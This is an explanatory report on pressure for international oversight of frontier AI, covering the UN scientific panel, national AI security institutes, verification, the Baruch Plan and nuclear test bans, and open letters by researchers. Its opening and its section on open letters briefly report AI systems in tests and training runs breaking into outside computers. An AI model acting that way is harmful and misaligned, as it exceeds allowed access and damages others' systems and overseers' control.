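# Public and expert pressure for international governance of AI

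## What international oversight of frontier AI would involve

International governance of frontier AI means rules, or at least shared procedures, that several countries apply to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. Very little of it exists. Demand for it grew fast in 2026, as AI systems in tests and training runs broke into outside computers. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Scientists, newspapers and employees of AI companies had asked for international oversight earlier, and governments now joined them. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed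 a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Advocates of international oversight of frontier AI want different things. Oversight can mean a panel of scientists, rules for testing, inspectors or penalties, and a government that would happily accept the panel may refuse the inspectors.

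### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes over time. Governments that want to regulate these models have not defined them much more precisely. The Australian government, which announced in November 2026 that it would legislate, describes them as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has not yet said which companies or models this covers.

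Making a frontier AI model starts with specialised chips. Nvidia in the United States designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. A single supplier has at least 80% of the world market at each of these steps, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A developer connects tens of thousands of the chips, or more, in a data centre so that they work as one machine.

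An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model receives a passage of text and guesses the next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and computers repeat this over trillions of fragments for weeks or months. Engineers measure the computing power used, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per fragment, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model then trains further by attempting tasks, and the developer's software rewards the successes.

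A trained model is stored as a file of weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which, according to the United Nations report, they have almost no ability to limit misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that two of these open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These results come from one institute's tests of one kind of ability, but if the pattern holds more widely, an agreement that covered only the leading closed models would keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for about half a year.

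A rule can set a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations, or a capability threshold, which covers any model that reaches a set level of ability, for example in cyberattack. People worry about models' abilities, but these are much harder to measure than compute, a physical quantity that can in principle be metered.

Few organisations can pay to train a frontier model. The United Nations report lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs, and says that access to existing frontier models increasingly helps in building the next ones, which favours whoever is already ahead. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 "notable" AI models, China 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91% of these models came from private firms. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters,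 and China had 15%. "Notable" is a broader class than "frontier", so the two countries' combined 94 of 107 notable models probably understates their share of frontier models.

Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies, so an international agreement has to cover only those companies. Their chips come through a supply chain narrow enough for governments to monitor. But the concentration also means that the two governments hosting these companies can make an agreement ineffective by staying out of it.

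### Four jobs that go by one name

The lightest task for an international body is assessing the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate change. Its scientists review published studies and report what the evidence supports and where it is thin, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The IPCC conducts no research of its own, and its findings do not oblige any state to act, but they give negotiators a common set of facts to start from.

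Setting standards goes further, because a standard sets out how people should act. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the common rules for pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other countries can refuse to let a badly supervised airline land, which gives its standards force. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a voluntary body that covers everything from screw threads to management systems, usually lack that force.

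International oversight of frontier AI would also require someone to check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material by sending inspectors into facilities, where they count and weigh material, check seals and cameras, and compare their findings with the state's reports. States created the agency in 1957, eleven years after the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, stressed in July 2026 that the agency works inside the places where people handle the material, and that it gives countries with no nuclear programme an assurance none of them could produce alone.

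The IAEA cannot punish states itself. When its board finds a state in breach, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Enforcement is the job that states guard most closely, as the Council's rules show. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. A Security Council penalty against either country for breaking an AI agreement is therefore unrealistic.

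Each stage of international oversight depends on the ones before it. A rule needs an agreed way of measuring what it limits, inspectors need a written rule to check compliance against, and a council can penalise a breach only after someone has established that it occurred.

### What exists at the end of 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without a vote, to synthesise existing research. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts, with no more than two of any nationality, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and their work does not cover military AI. The United States had turned against the project by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the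 members. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed and China and Russia in favour.

Because the Panel has no powers, its influence depends on its credibility, which critics have already questioned. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products it assesses. These links do not show that any finding is wrong. The Panel's founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it makes such links likely by funding the secretariat "within existing resources" and inviting companies and foundations to make up the difference with voluntary gifts. Tony Oweke, who negotiated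 on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this type need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and decline when they lose that balance.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civil society meet for at most two days a year. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Many of those countries had never taken part in such talks before. The Dialogue makes no decisions, but its co-chairs produce a summary. At the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings",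 and the Assembly may reconsider both bodies' mandates in the session that opens that September. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that this review is the only scheduled chance to give them "more teeth", although any member state can propose a new resolution at any time.

Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. According to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a signatory. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief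 calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Gill had already lowered expectations. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said in the Global Issues report, but something on which countries could build their own safety systems.

Checking models is the part of oversight with the widest gap between what is needed and what exists. National AI security institutes come closest to doing it. These government bodies run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, often before the developer releases it. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar ones. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its access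 depends on goodwill, partly that of the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). His government then pledged an extra £120 million to the institute (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which will pay for more testing but will not give the institute a right to access models.

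The American counterpart is weaker still. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, no permanent head, and no recent publications, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Some governments are moving towards compulsion. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and Australia's planned law would oblige companies to allow independent evaluation. But these powers cover companies that want to do business in a given market, and give no inspector the right to enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Accascina says that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

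Hard power over frontier models, where it exists, belongs to a single government. Other countries had no say in mid-2026 when, according to Accascina, an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, or two weeks later when the Commerce Department released it to roughly a hundred American institutions.

### Checking an agreement and blocking one

Verification means gathering and checking evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. A tax office does this when it compares a tax return with records from employers and banks. It checks whether the figures on the return are right and whether any income has been left out, which is harder to catch because nothing on the return points to it. Arms inspectors call these two tests correctness and completeness, and they call their equivalent of the tax return a declaration. In an AI agreement, a state might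 declare its large data centres and the training runs inside them, and inspectors would then check the list and look for sites missing from it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already applies a similar idea domestically, with companies disclosing how they manage risk and government bodies testing those claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach with the phrase in its title.

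A veto, in the broad sense used here, is any power of one state to block a decision. The five permanent members of the Security Council each have this power as a formal right. A consensus rule gives it to every participant, which tends to limit agreements to the least ambitious option. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons run on consensus. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, a report on the Barbados summit, notes that years after the talks began, participants could agree only to extend them until 2028.

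A state can also block an agreement by declining to join it. The Scientific Panel went ahead despite US opposition because the General Assembly decides by majority. But either the United States or China could defeat a limit on training frontier models by staying out, because three quarters of large-cluster computing power is in the United States and most of the rest is in China. Their agreements with each other so far, including a 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and a 2026 dialogue and hotline on AI, do not limit the models that either may train. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had committed itself to Guterres's framework.

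To bring about an agreement that binds states and that others can check, public demand has to persuade two governments, either of which can refuse. It also has to produce terms more precise than a call for oversight, because inspectors can check only what the text defines.

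## Two nuclear precedents, the Baruch Plan and the test ban

Public campaigns have twice brought a demand for international control of nuclear technology to a vote at the United Nations. The first campaign, between 1945 and 1949, called for an international authority to run atomic energy, and it failed completely. The second called for an end to nuclear test explosions. It won a treaty banning some tests in 1963 and one banning all tests in 1996, but the 1996 treaty has never entered into force. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI governance researchers mostly draw warnings from the first case.

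### Scientists take the bomb to the public

The idea of international control started inside the bomb project. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to begin negotiating before anyone used it. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, sent the War Department what is now called the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any later agreement to control the weapon. They proposed showing the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on an empty island. They suggested that an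 agreement could work by rationing uranium or tracking all the uranium mined. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that month that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

After Hiroshima the argument became public. On 18 August 1945 Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review of Literature*, published the editorial "Modern Man Is Obsolete". It argued that atomic war had made national sovereignty too dangerous to keep and that only a world government could prevent such a war. That autumn about thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby, give interviews and explain the physics to politicians. In December the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *One World or None*, a cheap paperback published in March 1946, included essays by Einstein, Bohr and Oppenheimer, and in it the physicist Philip Morrison imagined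 a Hiroshima-type bomb exploding over Manhattan. The book sold about 100,000 copies.

This campaign affected policy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that domestic pressure made President Truman commit to the principle of international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, publicly offered to give them up on certain conditions, and some of the people who made the offer meant it.

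But the public had no settled view of what those conditions should be. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, and 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. In October only 17% wanted control through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb in war. Politicians could cite these polls to support a wide range of policies. Opinion also shifted quickly. After newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946, support for cooperation dropped, even among scientists.

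Congress was also deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and the scientists' movement put most of its effort in 1946 into that debate. The scientists won civilian control with the Atomic Energy Act in August. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks the campaign left them little time to examine the American plan for international control.

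### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch's changes

At the end of 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to work out an American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Oppenheimer drafted most of their report, which they delivered on 16 March.

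The consultants concluded that inspection alone could not give security. A country that builds reactors and fuel plants for electricity has most of what it needs for a bomb, so an inspector at such a plant has to judge what its owners intend. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant in the world. States could do research and generate power under licence, using material that the Authority supplied. Because only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, and nobody would have to work out what it was for.

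Two other features dealt with cheating. The Authority would do its own weapons research, since inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a new route to a bomb. It would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would gain a large advantage.

The plan had technical weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing", the addition of another isotope to reactor fuel that was supposed to make it useless in a bomb and hard to purify again. Other scientists correctly criticized this idea within weeks. The plan also assumed that good uranium ore was rare enough for one agency to control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, points out that prospectors had found much more by the 1950s.

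Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be anyone's "messenger boy" and insisted on changes. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He asked for an early survey of the world's uranium, which in practice meant a survey of the Soviet Union's. His most important change was to add punishment for violations, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had deliberately left out.

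In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority, and asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". He wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over these penalties only. His reason was that punishment had to be quick, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

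The American press liked the speech. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates also applauded it but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". In London, The Spectator (1946) called for a pause in great speeches and a close factual study of what atomic power could do.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order of the steps. It began with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones, which only the United States had.

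| | Acheson–Lilienthal report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | International authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants and licenses the rest; private firms keep a role in mining | States keep everything |
| Inspection | Secondary, because the authority runs the plants | Free access for the authority's staff, with an early survey of uranium | A committee to oversee compliance, with no detailed powers |
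| Order of steps | Control in stages; American bombs handed over late, with no date for stopping production | Control first; American production stops once the system works | Ban first; all bombs destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | None specified | Swift penalties for listed offences | Left to each state's own laws |
| Veto | Not mentioned | No veto over penalties | Security Council veto stays |

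The talks went on for six months and changed very little. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission kept meeting until July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

### Did the veto kill the plan?

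The most common short explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is Soviet opposition. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime bomb programme, attributes the Soviet abstention to Moscow's refusal to give up its veto. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a recent essay for readers worried about AI, says that the Soviet Union blocked the proposal in the Security Council.

The December 1946 vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, where no member had a veto, and the report passed. (In one passage, Zaidi and Dafoe also place the vote in the Security Council.) The Soviet Union cast a formal veto in June 1948, when the Security Council voted on the commission's work, but by then the commission had reported that it was deadlocked and asked to suspend its meetings.

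There is little evidence for a looser version of this explanation, that the Soviet Union would have accepted the plan had Baruch not tried to remove the veto. Moscow gave some ground on the veto, and the two sides came no closer. In early December the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the United Nations that the Security Council's unanimity rule would not apply to the daily work of inspectors. That left only the veto over punishment in dispute, which several Americans thought worthless. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Losing a vote was not going to stop a great power caught building atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto "strategically irrelevant".

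The majority's draft separated the veto over inspection from the veto over punishment. A New Zealand parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand quotes treaty recommendations under which no government could use a veto "to obstruct the course of control or inspection", with a further clause on punishment. The limit on vetoing inspections mattered a good deal, because inspectors can do little if they need the inspected state's permission. Baruch focused mostly on punishment, and he could hardly compromise on it after telling the American public how important it was.

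Stalin's determination to have his own bomb is a much better explanation. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines the cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged during the talks, which show Stalin carefully editing the Soviet position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the delegation looked as if it opposed all verification, and within a month Stalin had approved a line calling for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Holloway reads this as an effort to deny the Americans a propaganda victory, not as evidence that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building the bomb.

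A recollection that old may be unreliable, but a remark made at the time supports it. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his country was not interested in the proposals and wanted to pursue its own policy without "interference or control from the outside".

Sobolev's phrase also covers the fear of inspection, which would have been a serious obstacle even for a less determined Soviet leader. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have produced a map of Soviet mines and laboratories, and some American generals were arguing for a preventive attack on those sites. In June 1947 Gromyko offered periodic inspection of plants that states declared, with special investigations if someone suspected a breach. The commission's majority thought a hidden programme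 would escape this inspection. The offer would have helped check that a declaration was correct, but would have done much less to check that it was complete.

Another dispute was over who had to disarm first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and its scientific progress before the United States gave up its bombs. Wallace complained to Truman that the Russians would have to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could quit partway through and keep what it had learned. When *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, first attacked the plan in detail, it objected to the stages rather than to the plan's limits on the Security Council veto.

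The order of steps Gromyko proposed was just as lopsided. The United States would have destroyed its whole arsenal before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building one. Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, argued that even a halt in American bomb production would raise a similar problem, because the Soviets would say that production was continuing in secret or that a large stockpile already existed. The stockpile at the end of 1946 was about seven bombs, and almost nobody in Washington knew the number.

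American reluctance was also a factor. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told people the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up. Anyone who believed him had no reason to accept a risky bargain in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe say that by the middle of that year the administration had given up on an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Oppenheimer, quoted by Summerscales, later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

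Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning that the plan would have failed even if negotiators had removed one or two of the causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have helped, but think a drastic change might have, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945. They also admit that the evidence on the Soviet side is thin and that this is only one case, which a single shock might have changed. Their conclusion still seems right, though some causes mattered more than others. Stalin's bomb programme and the problem of inspection would each probably have been enough alone. The order of steps made both worse, and the formal veto mattered least.

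In the broad sense of the word, though, a veto did decide the outcome, because the Soviet Union stayed out and kept building its bomb regardless of the Charter's voting rules. Public pressure had led the American government to negotiate, but it had no influence on Stalin and little on the terms Baruch wrote.

### A smaller demand, and a harder measurement

The campaign for a test ban asked for much less. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers expected. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew fell ill, and one died that September. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In 1957 Norman Cousins, who had spent 1945 calling for world government,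 helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, whose immediate aim was to stop the tests. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal signed by over 9,000 scientists.

The test-ban movement could point to a harm that anyone with the right instrument could measure. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body stores in bone in place of calcium, and researchers found it in milk and in children's teeth. Campaigners also had a specific demand, which was that governments stop testing nuclear weapons.

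Underground nuclear tests were harder to detect than tests in the open air. An open-air test produces a flash of light, sound waves and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. An underground test leaves little except a tremor, and thousands of natural tremors occur each year. The first movement of the ground can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer should be a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which sends a push in some directions and a pull in others. A clear initial pull at even one station therefore rules out an explosion. But when an event is small or distant, background noise hides the first movement and the method fails.

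In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide what a control system could detect. They agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which would detect underground explosions of five kilotons (about a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb) or more. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year of the same strength could be distinguished from explosions only by visiting the site. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began treaty negotiations that October based on the experts' findings, and all three stopped testing soon afterwards.

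The agreement rested on weak data, because the experts had records of just one fully contained underground test, a small American explosion in Nevada in 1957. The United States held more in autumn 1958, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that the Geneva estimates had been too optimistic. The first ground movement was harder to read than expected, and more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given size. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, which might shrink the signal by a factor of 300. A later experiment in a Mississippi salt dome found a factor of about 70. The Americans thought they were correcting the science, but to the Soviets they seemed to be reopening a settled deal to send more inspectors.

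### The argument over the number of inspections

In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year, which it could use on whatever events it found suspicious. The scientific dispute then became a negotiation over the number of inspections. The Americans first asked for about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory and had reduced this to seven by early 1963. The Soviets offered three, withdrew the offer, and made it again.

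If instruments recorded 100 unexplained events in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose where to go at random, three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test and seven visits a 53% chance. Real inspectors would do better, since satellites and spies would give them some idea where to look. The gap mattered, but either number would have made a long secret programme risky, and it is hard to believe that four extra visits a year were worth the loss of a complete ban.

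Each side was also confused about what the other had offered. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 accepting two or three inspections a year, because conversations with American officials had led him to think this would be enough. Kennedy replied that it was not. Cousins visited Khrushchev the following April as Kennedy's unofficial messenger and found him angry. Khrushchev said he had talked his ministers into accepting inspectors and the Americans had made him look foolish.

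The dispute over the number of inspections reflected the same fears as in 1946. Khrushchev saw inspectors as spies, and an American president needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where many members thought any number too low. The negotiators could not agree on underground tests, so they left them out of the ban. In July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow, the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal so long as their debris did not cross a border. The treaty has no inspectors, organisation or declarations. Each country was satisfied with monitoring the others using its own instruments. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

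The Partial Test Ban Treaty did what most of the public had asked for. The three governments ended their atmospheric tests, although France and China, which had not signed, continued theirs until 1974 and 1980. But the arms race continued through underground testing. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to get their support, and more nuclear explosions took place in the decades after the treaty than before it. Public pressure declined as the fallout did, and the complete ban took another 33 years.

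### Decades of seismology

The dispute greatly advanced seismology. From 1960 the US government paid for standard instruments at some 120 stations around the world, whose records also helped geologists establish plate tectonics. Researchers also found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions than the first movement. An earthquake usually makes much larger waves along the surface than an explosion whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong, so comparing the two kinds of wave distinguishes most events.

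Arguments over compliance continued even as instruments improved. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and during the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought the administration was overestimating the size of Soviet tests. The rock under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs more of a tremor than the old, hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet bomb of the same size gave a stronger signal. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up seismometers near the Kazakh site. In 1988 each government measured one explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

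Some non-nuclear states then tried to amend the 1963 treaty to make the ban complete. A majority of members could amend it, but that majority had to include the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. At a conference in January 1991 the United States said it would refuse, and the amendment failed.

### 1996 and the list of 44 states

The end of the Cold War changed the politics, and negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. Governments without nuclear weapons had more leverage than usual, and in 1995 they agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in return for the nuclear powers' promise of a test ban by the end of 1996. French tests in the Pacific that autumn caused protests and boycotts worldwide and made further delay more embarrassing.

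By then verification was no longer the main obstacle. The negotiators agreed on a worldwide network of 337 facilities to detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and to sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Members can also request on-site inspections, with no annual quota. An inspection goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council vote for it, so no single government can block it.

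The Geneva conference decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. It objected that the treaty set no timetable for the existing nuclear powers to disarm. It also objected to the rule that the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. The list covers the states that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors for power or research. Britain, Russia and China had wanted it to include India, Pakistan and Israel, because a ban that left those three free to test was worth less to them. India had already announced that it would not sign.

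Australia bypassed the block by taking the same text to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

That overcame India's veto over the text, but the list of 44 gave India and each of the 43 other governments a veto over the treaty's entry into force. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that very small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify. Nine of the 44 had then not ratified. Besides Russia, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed.

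The treaty has had some effect even though it is not yet in force. Only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, and the monitoring network detected all six of its tests, including the first in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place before many of the stations existed. American officials have accused Russia and China of much smaller experiments, near or below the size the instruments can identify. On-site inspections, which Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about, might settle such charges, but the treaty doesn't allow them until all 44 required states have ratified it and it enters into force.

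## Open letters by scientists and AI company staff

Linus Pauling's 1958 appeal against nuclear tests was an open letter, a public request whose influence depends on who signs it. AI researchers have published at least one such letter every year since March 2023. An open letter is easy to write and binds nobody, but it shows politicians and journalists that people who know a subject share a worry, and it shows each signatory that colleagues share it too. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, sought this second effect with its *Statement on AI Risk*, which it hoped would create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

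### Drafting a text and collecting names

A handful of people usually write the letters. Tolga Bilge, a mathematics master's student in Norway, led a team of five behind the October 2023 letter for an AI treaty, according to the group's press release on PRWeb (2023). David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, helped draft the October 2026 letter on AI break-ins. He said in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the drafters first talked with people in both AI and computer security. Companies sometimes take part too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by AI company staff, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

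Organisers generally approach well-known people before releasing a letter, because early names attract journalists and later signatories. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it appeared. The first five are chief scientists or chief research officers at Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler".

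Organisers also have to check that signatures are real. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, let anyone add a name to its open letter through a web form, and someone signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Two months later the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or in person, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Some people wanted to sign the staff statement of July 2026 without their employers or the public knowing. Of the 1,134 signatures in akrolsmir's copy of the statement, 267 are anonymous, so readers have to trust the organisers to have verified almost a quarter of them.

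A short open letter attracts more signatures than a precise one because each added claim gives someone a reason to refuse. Suppose a letter makes eight claims and 90% of the people approached accept each one. If their objections were independent, only 43% would accept all eight. People who accept one warning about AI tend to accept others, so the actual loss is smaller, but drafters still have good reason to cut claims.

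Whether AI company leaders sign an open letter depends less on its length than on what it commits them to. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 22-word extinction statement of 2023. None of them signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which is nearly as short but calls for a ban. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, notes similar absences from the September 2025 call for AI red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that an agreement would forbid outright. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had each signed or backed a text in 2023, but none of them signed this call for binding rules.

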